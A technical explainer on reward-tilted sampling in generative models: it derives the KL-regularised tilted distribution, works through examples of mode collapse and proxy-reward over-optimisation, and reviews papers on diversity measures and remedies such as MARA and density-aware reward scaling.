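# Why reward-tilted sampling over-optimises and loses diversity

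## What it means to tilt a generative model towards a reward

Reward-tilted sampling steers a generative model, a program that produces new text, images or other data at random, towards outputs that a scoring function rates highly. It makes high-scoring outputs more frequent and low-scoring ones rarer, and a single number sets how much the score counts. Developers use it to make image generators follow their prompts more closely and to make language models more helpful or less offensive. If the score counts too much, the samples can become near-copies of one or a few kinds of output, which researchers call mode collapse. The score can also keep rising while the quality it should measure falls, which is called over-optimisation.

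### Generative models and learned rewards

A generative model is a probability distribution p(x) over possible outputs x, together with a procedure for drawing from it. An autoregressive model, the kind behind most chatbots, writes a text by drawing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the tokens already there. To make a picture, a diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it over many small steps; to write text, it starts from a row of blanks and fills them in. *CREPE* (He, Jeha and colleagues, 2025) describes both kinds of diffusion. *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) treats diffusion and autoregressive models in one framework, since both pass through a chain of random unfinished states and only the finished output gets a score. The base model is the model before any reward is applied.

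The reward r(x) assigns a number to each output. Sometimes a program can compute it exactly, for instance by checking the answer to a puzzle. More often, a second neural network supplies it. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers train the network to predict which one they prefer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that such a network is always a stand-in for what people want. People also disagree about which output is better. In two well-known language-model projects that the paper cites, annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time.

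We therefore distinguish the proxy reward, which is the score in use, from the true reward, which is the quality it stands for. The two can differ widely in image generation. *MIRO* (Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues, 2026) trained one generator with only an aesthetic score as its guide. Its aesthetic score reached 6.65, compared with 5.18 for an ordinary model of the same size, but it scored 33 on GenEval, compared with 52 for the ordinary model. GenEval tests whether pictures contain the objects, numbers and colours in the prompt.

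### Deriving the tilted distribution

Maximising average reward is a poor goal for a steered model, because the average is highest when the model always produces the single best-scoring output, which leaves no diversity. Korbak and colleagues stress that this happens even with a perfect reward and a perfect search. They concede that in translation or summarisation one may want only the best answer, though even there, keeping a full distribution can show the model's uncertainty.

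The usual remedy is to charge the model for moving away from its base distribution. The charge is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a candidate distribution q is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) ).

It is zero when q and p are identical and positive otherwise, and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For example, if q keeps only a set of outputs that together make up a tenth of the base model's samples, and leaves their relative frequencies unchanged, its divergence from the base is log 10, or about 2.3 nats. If the set made up only a millionth of the samples, the divergence would be about 13.8 nats.

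The steered model should then maximise

E_q[r] − β · KL(q‖p),

where E_q[r] is the average reward under q. The temperature β works as an exchange rate: it fixes how much average reward each nat of movement must bring in.

This problem has an exact solution, and finding it takes no calculus. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from the one fact that KL is never negative, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) compresses the argument to a line. Gather the two terms of the objective into one sum:

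E_q[r] − β · KL(q‖p) = β · Σ q(x) · log( p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) / q(x) ).

The numerator p(x)·exp(r(x)/β) is not yet a distribution, because its values do not add up to one. Let Z be their total, and divide by it:

p_λ(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, with λ = 1/β.

Putting Z·p_λ(x) in place of the numerator splits the logarithm, and the objective becomes

β · log Z − β · KL(q‖p_λ).

The first term does not depend on q. The second is at most zero, and equals zero only when q equals p_λ. So the reward-tilted distribution p_λ is the unique maximiser, and any other distribution scores lower on the objective by exactly β times its divergence from p_λ. The only technical condition is that Z is finite, which holds whenever the reward has an upper limit. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) derives the same formula with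 calculus, setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero to get log q(x) = log p(x) + r(x)/β + constant.

The formula long predates its use in AI. Physicists know it as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, control theorists arrived at it in the 2000s, and language model researchers largely rediscovered it, according to Dymetman. Korbak and colleagues interpret it as Bayes' rule, where the base model is the prior, exp(r(x)/β) serves as the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior.

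When β is very large, r(x)/β is close to zero for every output, so the tilted distribution is almost the same as the base model. For an output whose reward is δ below the maximum, tilting multiplies its probability relative to the best output by exp(−δ/β). This factor goes to zero as β does, so in the limit only the highest-reward outputs keep any probability. That limit is plain reward maximisation, but only among outputs to which the base model gives some probability, as *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes. Between the two extremes, no other distribution achieves the same average reward as the tilted one with a smaller KL divergence from the base model.

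The tilt strength, λ = 1/β, is often more convenient than β, since a higher λ gives the reward more weight. λ is meaningful only relative to the reward's scale. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a tilt strength of 10 may tilt the model by very different amounts in two experiments.

The formula defines the target distribution but doesn't provide a way to sample from it. The simplest exact method is rejection sampling, which draws x from the base model, keeps it with probability exp(λ(r(x) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward, and otherwise discards it and draws again. The number of draws needed rises steeply when good outputs are rare. Most practical samplers instead build on a method that Madhow and colleagues describe, which tilts each step of generation slightly. The correct factor at each step is the exponential of a "soft value", the logarithm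 of the average of exp(r/β) over all the ways the base model might finish the current state. With exact soft values, the finished outputs follow the tilted distribution. Exact soft values aren't available for a half-denoised picture, so real samplers use estimates, which introduce errors.

Korbak and colleagues conclude that choosing a target distribution and approximating it are separate tasks, and that either can fail on its own. If the samples are disappointing, the target distribution may lack diversity or the sampler may not reach it, but the reward itself may also be wrong.

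### Four modes and one overrated output

Suppose a model produces four distinct kinds of output, A, B, C and D. Each is a mode, meaning that it has substantial probability under the model's distribution. The proxy reward equals the true reward for A, B and C, but is twice the true reward for D, the rarest of the four.

| Mode | Base probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
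| B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

At λ = 1, D's base probability of 0.1 gets multiplied by e², which makes 0.74. A's 0.4 times e makes 1.09. The four products add up to 3.72, and dividing by that total leaves D with 20% and A with 29%. The same sum at other strengths gives:

| λ | A | B | C | D | Effective modes | KL (nats) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
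|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 3.6 | 0 | 1.26 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 29% | 27% | 24% | 20% | 4.0 | 0.06 | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2% | 4% | 13% | 80% | 1.9 | 1.47 | 1.88 | 1.07 |
| 10 | <0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 99% | 1.1 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 1.01 |

The effective number of modes is the exponential of the entropy, where entropy is −Σ p(x)·log p(x). Ecologists have long measured diversity this way, and *The Vendi Score* (2022) brought the method into machine learning. *Applications of the Vendi score in genomic epidemiology* (2025) explains that a community with a value of h is as diverse as one with h equally common species. The base model has 3.6 effective modes rather than 4 because A turns up four times as often as D.

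In the second row, the mild tilt has raised diversity. D is rare and scores well, so a small tilt evens out the four modes, which are almost level at about λ = 1.3, with shares of 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%. D crowds out the others only at higher λ. If the proxy had favoured A, the most common mode, entropy would have fallen from the start. At small λ, the effect on diversity depends on whether the reward favours common or rare outputs.

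It is easy to get this wrong. An appendix to *MIRO* contains a theorem that the tilted distribution always has lower entropy than the base (unless the reward is constant), and the proof rests on the identity "tilted entropy = base entropy − KL". For the λ = 1 row that identity predicts 1.28 − 0.06 = 1.22 nats, or 3.4 effective modes. The actual entropy is 1.38 nats, or 4.0 modes. The correct statement is

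entropy of p_λ = −Σ p_λ(x)·log p(x) − KL(p_λ‖p).

The first term on the right is the cross-entropy to the base, and it grows when the tilt moves probability to outputs that are unlikely under the base model. It is guaranteed to equal the base entropy for every reward only when the base is uniform. According to the same theorem, the average squared distance between samples must also shrink, but the example contradicts this too. If outputs of different modes are at distance 1 and outputs of the same mode are at distance 0, the average rises from 0.70 at λ = 0 to 0.75 at λ = 1, then falls to 0.34 at λ = 5. The theorem's remaining claim, that probability concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs as β approaches zero, is correct. A strong enough tilt towards a single best output does destroy diversity, but a weak one may not. If samples from a weak tilt look too similar, the sampler may be at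 fault.

As λ rises, the mean proxy reward increases at a rate equal to the variance of the reward under the tilted distribution. The probability of each output changes at the rate p_λ(x)·(r(x) − mean reward), so outputs gain probability if their reward is above the current mean and lose it if below. Multiplying this rate by r(x) and summing over outputs gives the variance. In the example, the variance is 0.094 at λ = 0, 0.131 at λ = 1, 0.068 at λ = 5 and 0.004 at λ = 10. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) proves that KL grows at λ times this variance.

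Under exact tilting, the mean proxy reward changes with λ at a rate equal to its variance. A variance is never negative, so the mean cannot fall as λ increases, and its rise is no evidence that the outputs have improved. The mean true reward changes at a rate equal to the *covariance* of the two rewards under the tilt, which can be positive or negative (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves a version of this for tilts of any size). Here the covariance starts out positive, because B and C have higher true rewards as well as higher proxy scores. It turns negative near λ = 1.3, once most of the probability the tilt adds goes to D. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 10 raises the mean proxy reward by only 0.12, while adding another 0.74 nats of KL divergence and removing nearly all the remaining variety.

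In this example, collapse and over-optimisation occur together only because the overrated mode also has the highest score. If D's true reward were 2.0, the tilt would be the same and the samples at λ = 10 would be no more diverse, but their mean true reward would be 1.99.

The example is also easy to sample from. Rejection sampling would need about two draws per accepted output at λ = 1, eight at λ = 5 and ten at λ = 10, and never more than ten, since the base model produces D one time in ten. For a real model, the best-scoring outputs may be one in a million or rarer. The maximum number of draws is then correspondingly higher, which is why practical methods approximate the tilted distribution.

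### Measuring diversity

Modes are easy to count when they are labelled, but images and essays don't come with such labels, so researchers measure diversity indirectly, and each measure is incomplete. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier work outside machine learning in separating diversity into three components: variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the items fill them) and disparity (how different the categories are from one another). The effective number of modes reflects variety and balance but not disparity, so four breeds of terrier count for as much as a terrier, a teapot, a bridge and a galaxy. The Vendi score also accounts for disparity, but it depends on a good measure of similarity. It is the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues of a matrix of pairwise similarities, and a score of v means the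 set is as diverse as v completely dissimilar samples.

Entropy also depends on what it is measured over. For language models, a common choice that takes little compute is token entropy, the average uncertainty about the next token. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that it can be a misleading measure of diversity. They compared a standard reinforcement-learning method with self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer. On science questions, the self-distilled models had higher token entropy, yet drawing more answers from them solved fewer new problems. In a path-finding task, token entropy did not distinguish ordinary reinforcement learning from a version with an added diversity bonus, although the second explored clearly more kinds of route. Token entropy can be high because the wording is uncertain, even if the model gives the same solution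 every time. Image entropy has a similar weakness. Its one-dimensional form describes the spread of grey levels but ignores where they fall in the picture, as *Generalizing Alignment Paradigm of Text-to-Image Generation with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2024) acknowledges.

Mean pairwise distance, the average distance between all pairs of samples, is probably the most common measure of diversity. For images, the distance often comes from LPIPS, which compares the internal activations that two pictures produce in a pre-trained image-recognition network. *SwiftExplorer* (2026) uses mean pairwise LPIPS, where a higher value means the images are less alike. Another option is the angle between two images' vectors in CLIP, a network that maps images and texts into one space according to their meaning. This distance depends more on content, whereas LPIPS depends more on appearance.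 Both averages can hide mode collapse, because a sampler can lose half its modes and keep its score if the remaining modes are further apart. For example, four equally common modes at distance 1 from each other give an average of 0.75, as do two equally common modes at distance 1.5.

Su and colleagues tested for this kind of failure. They built sets of 10,000 items that differed in only one of variety, balance or disparity, over five levels, and checked whether each measure put the levels in the right order. Several alternatives beat mean pairwise distance on all three components, and a measure called graph entropy did best overall. But the sets were very large and consisted of simulated vectors and Wikipedia texts, so it is unclear whether this ranking of measures carries over to eight images from one prompt.

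Truncated CLIP entropy takes another route. Ibarrola and Grace (2024), in *Measuring Diversity in Co-creative Image Generation*, map each image to its CLIP vector, treat the vectors as a single bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud, and compute the entropy of that cloud from its covariance matrix. CLIP vectors have 512 dimensions and a typical set has far fewer images, which makes the full formula break down, so they keep only the K largest eigenvalues s₁, …, s_K:

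TCE = (K/2)·log(2πe) + ½·Σ log s_k.

To test the score, Ibarrola and Grace made sets of pictures of the same object (a canoe, a dog, a coffee mug) in usual places, in absurd places and in different artistic styles. The sets with absurd places scored highest. Changes of style affected the score less than changes of content, whereas the same formula with a different image network gave styles and absurd places about the same score. A collapse in style could therefore have little effect on the score. The score also assumes that the images form a single cloud, so it can miss the difference between several tight clusters and one broad smear, which can have the same covariance. Ibarrola and Grace had not yet compared the scores with human judgements. Published figures may also not be directly comparable, because *SwiftExplorer* drops the constant first term, which is 28.4 for K = 20.

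For text, the traditional measure is distinct n-grams, the number of different n-word sequences in a set of outputs divided by the total number of such sequences. It needs no neural network, but it measures only wording, so ten paraphrases of one idea score well. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) applied it to text that several samplers had steered towards a reward at λ = 10. These samplers generate a group of candidates in parallel and copy the promising ones during generation. Their distinct n-gram scores were broadly similar, and the score was slightly higher for best-of-n, which draws n independent samples and keeps the one with the highest reward. The paper reports no strong mode collapse. That may be right, but distinct n-grams would hardly have detected a collapse onto one theme expressed in varied words.

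Measured diversity depends on which samples are compared. A sampler that works on a group of candidates together can return eight near-copies in one run and something quite different in the next. In the extreme case, each run returns copies of a single mode, and the mode varies between runs exactly as the tilted distribution prescribes, so there is no diversity within a run even though the diversity across runs is correct. Within-run diversity is what matters to someone looking at one screen of options, the situation for which Ibarrola and Grace define their measure. One output from each of many independent runs is better evidence of whether a sampler reaches its target.

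Published comparisons sometimes mix the effect of the tilt with the effect of copying between candidates. *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (2025) illustrates the effect of λ by showing four independent samples from the base model above groups of jointly steered samples at several strengths. The pictures cannot show whether any loss of variety in the lower rows comes from the stronger tilt or from the copying. *Multilevel and Sequential Monte Carlo for Training-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2026) measures within-run diversity more carefully, by counting how many of the early candidates have descendants in the final set. It notes that this count means nothing for methods that follow a single candidate, so for those methods it uses FID, a distance between the generated images and a reference collection. Ibarrola and Grace point out that FID gives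 a worse score to a set that is more varied than the reference.

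## A language model rewarded for answering 1 or 2: when the target itself has one mode

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights so that outputs with a high reward become more likely. If the objective includes the KL penalty, the distribution that maximises it is the reward-tilted target described above. Researchers have often reported that models lose diversity during this training, and they usually attribute the loss to the training process, for instance to too little exploration. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that the target itself often has only one mode at commonly used settings, so even a perfect optimiser would produce a collapsed model.

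### Comparing two outputs under the tilt

Their main tool is the ratio between the probabilities of two outputs, y₁ and y₂. Dividing one tilted probability, p(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z, by the other cancels Z, which nobody can compute for a large model, and taking logarithms leaves

log( p_λ(y₁) / p_λ(y₂) ) = log( p(y₁) / p(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

For any two outputs, the tilted log-ratio is the base log-ratio plus the reward gap divided by β. You can compute both terms before training, so you can check in advance which output the target favours and by how much.

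Suppose the base model gives two outputs the same probability, and their rewards differ by 0.1. The target makes the better one 2.7 times as likely at β = 0.1 and 22,000 times as likely at β = 0.01. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as commonly used, the ratio is e^100, or about 2.7×10^43. If a reward model scores one good poem at 1.0 and another at 0.9, a model that matches this target will almost never write the second. The ratio stays below ten to one only if β is above about 0.043.

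The optimum under KL regularisation gives every output a probability above zero as long as the base model does. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers this as a proof that KL regularisation avoids mode collapse, but a probability above zero can still be too small for the output to appear in practice. If an output has probability 10^−43, a model that had drawn a billion samples every second since the Big Bang would almost certainly never have produced it.

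When the two answers have equal rewards, the target keeps the base model's ratio between their probabilities at every β. This is usual in training on mathematics, where a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the base model writes one correct solution 15 times as often as another, so does the target. Lowering β makes wrong answers rarer but doesn't change that ratio.

Whether this counts as collapse depends on the definition. GX-Chen and colleagues call a distribution multimodal only if all high-reward outputs have a high probability, and a ratio of 15 to 1 may well fail that test. But the tilt has not reduced diversity among the correct answers. As β falls, the target approaches the base model restricted to correct answers, so any remaining imbalance comes from the base model. "Designed to mode collapse" describes unequal rewards at a low β much better than it describes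 this case.

If both the rewards and the base probabilities differ, the two terms can cancel. The outputs are equally likely under the tilt when

β = ( r(y₂) − r(y₁) ) / ( log p(y₁) − log p(y₂) ).

In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one mode has reward 0.75 and base log-probability −4.05, and another has reward 1.0 and log-probability −5.95. The formula gives the two modes equal probability at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. As expected, the lower-reward mode was more likely at β = 0.15 and the higher-reward mode was more likely at β = 0.10. At β = 0.01, the higher-reward mode would be about ten billion times as likely as the other.

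With more than two modes, generally no single β makes them all equally likely. Modes A to D came close only because their numbers were convenient.

### The experiment

GX-Chen and colleagues tested equal rewards by asking Qwen2.5-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, to pick 1 or 2 uniformly at random and write its choice between answer tags. Either number earned a reward of 1, and anything else earned 0. They trained the model for about 500 steps, using several random seeds and values of β between 0.001 and 0.03, and counted its answers during training.

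Most runs reached a reward of about 1, so the model learned the format. But in all except one of the ordinary runs, it ended up giving only one of the two answers, usually "1", which the base model already favoured.

The ratio formula doesn't predict this outcome. Both answers earn the same reward, so the target keeps the base model's ratio between them. If the base model chose "1" in 60% of its valid replies, "1" would also make up 60% of valid replies under the target. The runs that ended on "2" are even further from the target, since no β makes the less likely of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one. So the target can explain why training didn't even out the two answers, but something else must have driven the probability of one of them to zero.

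However, the objective penalises divergence from the target only weakly, by β per nat. With a 60/40 target, a model that always answers "1" has a divergence of log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats. At β = 0.001, the penalty is 0.0005 units of reward, as much as the model would lose from one badly formatted reply in 2,000. Even at β = 0.03, the penalty is only 0.015. A small but persistent push during training could outweigh that.

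### Why training goes past the target

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, identify such a push. They reduce the model to a table with one adjustable number for each outcome, convert those numbers into probabilities with the usual softmax function, and follow exact gradient ascent on the average reward. Let p_i be the current probability of outcome i, and let a_i be its advantage, meaning its reward minus the current average. Then

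d/dt log( p_i / p_j ) = p_i·a_i − p_j·a_j.

The factor p_i appears because the model learns from its own samples, and more of those samples contain frequent outcomes. Two outcomes with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more likely one gets the larger update. This makes it even more likely, so its next update is larger still. Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable for any model that maximises average reward, even with perfect exploration.

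When rewards are equal, calling collapse "inevitable" needs a qualification, because the push towards it weakens as the model improves. Once nearly all replies are valid, the average reward is close to 1, so a valid reply has almost no advantage. Suppose a model starts with 30% "1", 20% "2" and 50% invalid replies. In a numerical solution of the equations, the share of "1" among valid replies rises from 60% to about 82% by the time invalid replies fall to 1%, and to about 93% when they fall to 0.1%. Exact training on equal rewards would therefore take a very long time to collapse completely. A KL penalty would also eventually stop the drift towards "1", though its effect is weak at β = 0.001.

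Random sampling probably explains much of the remaining collapse. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, studied group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method that draws a group of answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. In a small simulated problem, they gave all correct answers the same starting probability and left out the KL penalty. The model still collapsed onto an arbitrary one of them. Whichever answer happened to come up more often in a group received more reinforcement, and so came up more often in the next group. An answer whose probability is far below 1/K rarely appears in a group of K, and it cannot recover unless it appears. This would explain the runs that ended on "2".

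Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, disagree with Sinha and colleagues about what happens without noise. In their own analysis, GRPO without noise leaves the ratio between correct answers unchanged. Noise from small batches makes the ratio wander until one answer has taken over, much as a gene variant with no advantage can spread through a population by chance. The disagreement comes from how each analysis measures the size of a training step. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use a geometry in which the log-ratio changes at a rate of a_i − a_j, without the factors p_i and p_j, so the ratio between equally rewarded answers stays constant. A real language model shares its weights across all outputs and follows neither equation exactly.

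The 1-or-2 runs can't rule out pure drift, which would also end on "1" more often than on "2". A neutral variant's chance of taking over equals its initial share, and "1" starts with the larger share.

The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose is to divide each reward by the current probability of its outcome, which cancels the troublesome factor. The log-ratio then changes at the rate

( r_i − r_j ) − ( p_i − p_j )·R,

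where R is the sum of the rewards of all outcomes. If two rewards are equal, only the second term remains, and it pulls back whichever outcome is ahead. The process settles when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward.

In practice they estimate the probabilities by counting replies. Suppose that 12 of 16 replies say "1" and 4 say "2". Each "1" gets a reward of 1/0.75, or 1.33, and each "2" gets 1/0.25, or 4. The average reward is 2, so GRPO makes "1" less likely and "2" more likely. If all 16 replies say "1", they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing. The correction can therefore make a rare answer more likely only if that answer still appears among the replies.

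Sinha and colleagues tested the correction on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles that each have several known valid answers. They fine-tuned Gemma-3 4B, a small language model, and counted how many of the valid answers it found. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the correction raised the share found from 16% to 44% for causal graphs, from 32% to 90% for block structures and from 10% to 61% for logical expressions. The gains depend on the settings. The result for causal graphs ranged from 18% to 44% across different group sizes and lower limits on the estimated probabilities, with no steady trend.

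In a grid world with two equally rewarded end points, an initial imbalance can come from the number of paths to each. There are 35 paths to one end point and 7 to the other, so sampling paths uniformly would reach the first five times as often. GRPO reached both early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples went to the first, despite an entropy bonus. With the correction, both end points kept comparable shares of the samples, though the model still used only a few of the available paths to each.

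### Whether reverse KL is to blame

The best-known explanation for mode collapse is instead that training minimises the reverse KL divergence, which is "mode-seeking". The reverse KL from the model q to the target, KL(q‖p_λ), averages over the model's samples, so it penalises the model heavily for producing outputs that are rare under the target and only lightly for missing likely ones. The forward KL, KL(p_λ‖q), averages over samples from the target, so it penalises those omissions heavily.

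*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, works out a simple case exactly. The target is a mixture of non-overlapping components with weights w_i, and the model is restricted to one of them. Choosing component i gives a reverse KL of −log w_i, which is smallest for the heaviest component. With weights of 60% and 40%, the reverse KL is 0.51 nats for the first component and 0.92 nats for the second, so minimising it leaves the model with only the first.

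A model that can represent both components can do better by matching the target, which brings the divergence to zero. GX-Chen and colleagues show this in two simulations. When they fitted a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimising reverse KL placed the curve on one peak, while minimising forward KL spread it across both. When they gave the model a separate probability for each value, it reproduced the target with either divergence. They argue that mode-seeking is a property of restrictive model families and need not carry over to flexible ones such as language models.

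For the 1-or-2 task this argument is convincing. A language model can surely represent any mixture of two short answers, so a restrictive family can't be the cause. Putting a forward KL in the penalty didn't prevent the collapse either. That change also gives training a different target,

β·p(y) / ( Λ − r(y) ),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to one. Equally rewarded outputs keep their base ratio here too. Unequal rewards do far less damage: for two equally likely outputs with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, at β = 0.001, the ratio is about 200 to 1 instead of 10^43 to 1. For most purposes that is still one mode. GX-Chen and colleagues also prove that, in general, training with a forward-KL penalty does not amount to minimising a forward KL to any fixed target, so the usual intuition about covering all modes doesn't apply to it.

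Other researchers still blame reverse KL. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) call the choice of divergence a neglected key to the problem, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) traces the collapse of several training methods to it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues more specifically that reverse KL drives collapse under misspecification, when the model cannot represent its target. Nobody knows how closely a language model can match the ideal distribution over long mathematical proofs, so misspecification may occur there even though it does not when the answer is "1" or "2".

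Experiments also give some evidence that the direction of the KL divergence matters. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) fixes one explicit target and trains towards it with divergences ranging from reverse to forward KL. Those at the forward end preserve more of the base model's diversity but lose some precision. The choice of divergence made a difference only because not every run reached the target. More diversity isn't always useful. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared both directions as penalties in mathematics training and got better results with reverse KL, probably because forward KL kept entropy higher than the task required.

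GX-Chen and colleagues are right about where perfect training ends up, but the choice of divergence can still affect where an imperfect run stops. Training on reverse KL uses the model's own samples, so an answer that no longer appears in them produces no signal. Training on forward KL would need samples from the target, which are hard to get. For example, FlowRL trains towards a distribution shaped by the reward but, as *Beyond Mode Collapse* points out, still minimises reverse KL. In the HypoSpace tests it found only 13%, 27% and 11% of the valid answers, about as few as GRPO.

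The conference version of the GX-Chen paper, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026), makes a more careful claim than the first version. According to its abstract, the regulariser determines both the shape of the target and the divergence that training implicitly minimises.

### MARA: changing the reward to change the target

If the target has one mode, a better optimiser won't help, so GX-Chen and colleagues change the target. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), alters the rewards within each training batch:

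1. Sample a batch of outputs and score them.
2. Set a threshold τ. Outputs that score at least τ count as good. When the range of the reward is known, τ can be a constant, and otherwise it can be an upper percentile of the batch.
3. Among the good outputs, pick the one with the highest probability under the base model. This is the anchor, z.
4. Replace the reward of every good output y with r(z) + β·( log p(z) − log p(y) ), and leave the other rewards alone.
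5. Train as usual on the new rewards.

The new reward compensates for a low base probability. After tilting, every good output has the same weight, p(z)·exp(r(z)/β), whatever its own p(y) and r(y) were, so all good outputs are equally likely under the new target. The change in reward is small. At β = 0.01, an output 15 times rarer than the anchor gets a bonus of 0.01 × log 15, or 0.027.

MARA also affects the path of training. For a good output, the new reward combined with the KL penalty depends only on the output's current probability, and is higher for less likely outputs. This acts like an entropy bonus applied only to good outputs, and it counteracts the drift described above. In the 1-or-2 task, many MARA runs gave both answers about equally often while keeping the format correct.

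For a more realistic test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 10,000 user prompts with a learned reward model. They sampled ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and scored them with a different reward model. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, a similar method that measures each answer's reward against the average reward of the others in its group.

| Model | Training reward | Held-out reward | N-gram diversity | Semantic diversity | Distinct answers out of 10 |
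|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA clearly made the wording more varied. Semantic diversity, a mean pairwise distance based on meaning, fell below the base model's level under every method and was lowest for MARA with reverse KL. The last column counts answers that differ in substance. Its standard errors are about 0.25, so the reverse-KL result is indistinguishable from the others and the forward-KL result is only suggestive. MARA ignores differences in score above the threshold, so training may exploit small errors in the reward less. This could explain the higher held-out reward, but the experiment didn't test it.

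The results on molecules are similar. Drug designers use language models that write molecules as strings of characters, and they want many different candidates from a limited number of compute-heavy simulations. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a leading method of this kind, and allowed 10,000 evaluations of the reward. On one task, the average number of unique molecules scoring above 0.80 rose from 6,569 to 6,834, and on a harder one it rose from 5,433 to 5,635. At a second reward weight, however, REINVENT without MARA found more molecules in three of four comparisons.

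The measures of the molecules' structural diversity hardly changed. One of them, the number of molecules one can pick that are all well separated from each other, went from 67 to 59 on the easier task and from 35 to 36 on the harder one. In a similar test with a different protein, Sinha and colleagues also got more high-scoring molecules from their correction, but they didn't report structural diversity.

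A likely reason is that MARA equalises individual outputs without grouping them by kind. A thousand good paraphrases of one idea and a single good statement of another count as 1,001 outputs, so the first idea gets nearly all the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues present MARA's lack of an external diversity measure as an advantage, and it does keep the method simple. But Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar object that plain entropy bonuses also can't distinguish a rephrasing from a new strategy. They propose an additional penalty for concentrating on correct answers with similar meanings.

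### Targets proportional to the reward

The correction by Sinha and colleagues leads to another kind of target, in which the probability of an output is proportional to its reward: p*(y) = r(y)/R. There is no exponential and no β, and the base model plays no part unless one adds a KL charge. Four invented outputs show how the targets differ, with β = 0.01 and, for MARA, a threshold of 0.8:

| Output | Base probability | Reward | Ordinary tilt | MARA | Proportional to reward |
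|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 45% | 1.0 | 94% | 33% | 33% |
| Q | 3% | 1.0 | 6% | 33% | 33% |
| S | 12% | 0.9 | 0.001% | 33% | 30% |
| T | 40% | 0.1 | ≈0% | ≈0% | 3% |

The proportional target keeps S without anyone having to choose a threshold. Its weakness is that it gives too much probability to poor outputs like T. Poor outputs usually far outnumber good ones, and a hundred outputs like T would together get 78% of the probability. The other two targets would still give them almost none. The proportional target also depends on where the reward scale has its zero. Adding 1 to every reward doesn't change the ordinary tilt, but it reduces the ratio of P's probability to T's under the proportional target from 10 to less than 2. Doubling every reward strengthens the ordinary tilt but doesn't change the proportional target.

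Counting outcomes works for the numbers 1 and 2 but not for images, which never repeat exactly. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) instead divides each output's reward by a measure of crowding, the sum of its similarities to all members of its group. Similarity falls off with distance like a bell curve of width h, so an output with many near-copies has its reward cut.

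The first test of density scaling was a navigation task with four equally good destinations. GRPO sent all its samples to one of them. With density scaling, the shares were 25%, 25%, 26% and 24%. A GFlowNet, a type of model designed to sample in proportion to reward, was less even, with shares from 19% to 32%. GRPO had the highest average reward of the three, at 6.96 compared with 4.59 for density scaling, because it stayed close to the top of a single peak.

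Shekhawat and colleagues then trained a small language model to rewrite prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator that they left unchanged. One of their rewards was 1 if the image matched the original prompt with a CLIP similarity above 0.2, and 0 otherwise. On everyday scenes, density scaling raised the Vendi score from 9.5 to 20.1 compared with GRPO, but the average CLIP similarity fell from 0.26 to 0.22, close to the cut-off. One would expect this from a target that does not favour good matches over bare passes. MARA's threshold carries the same risk. When the reward also depended on how well the image matched and on its aesthetic quality, the Vendi score rose less, from 8.8 to 13.0, and the similarity stayed at 0.24.

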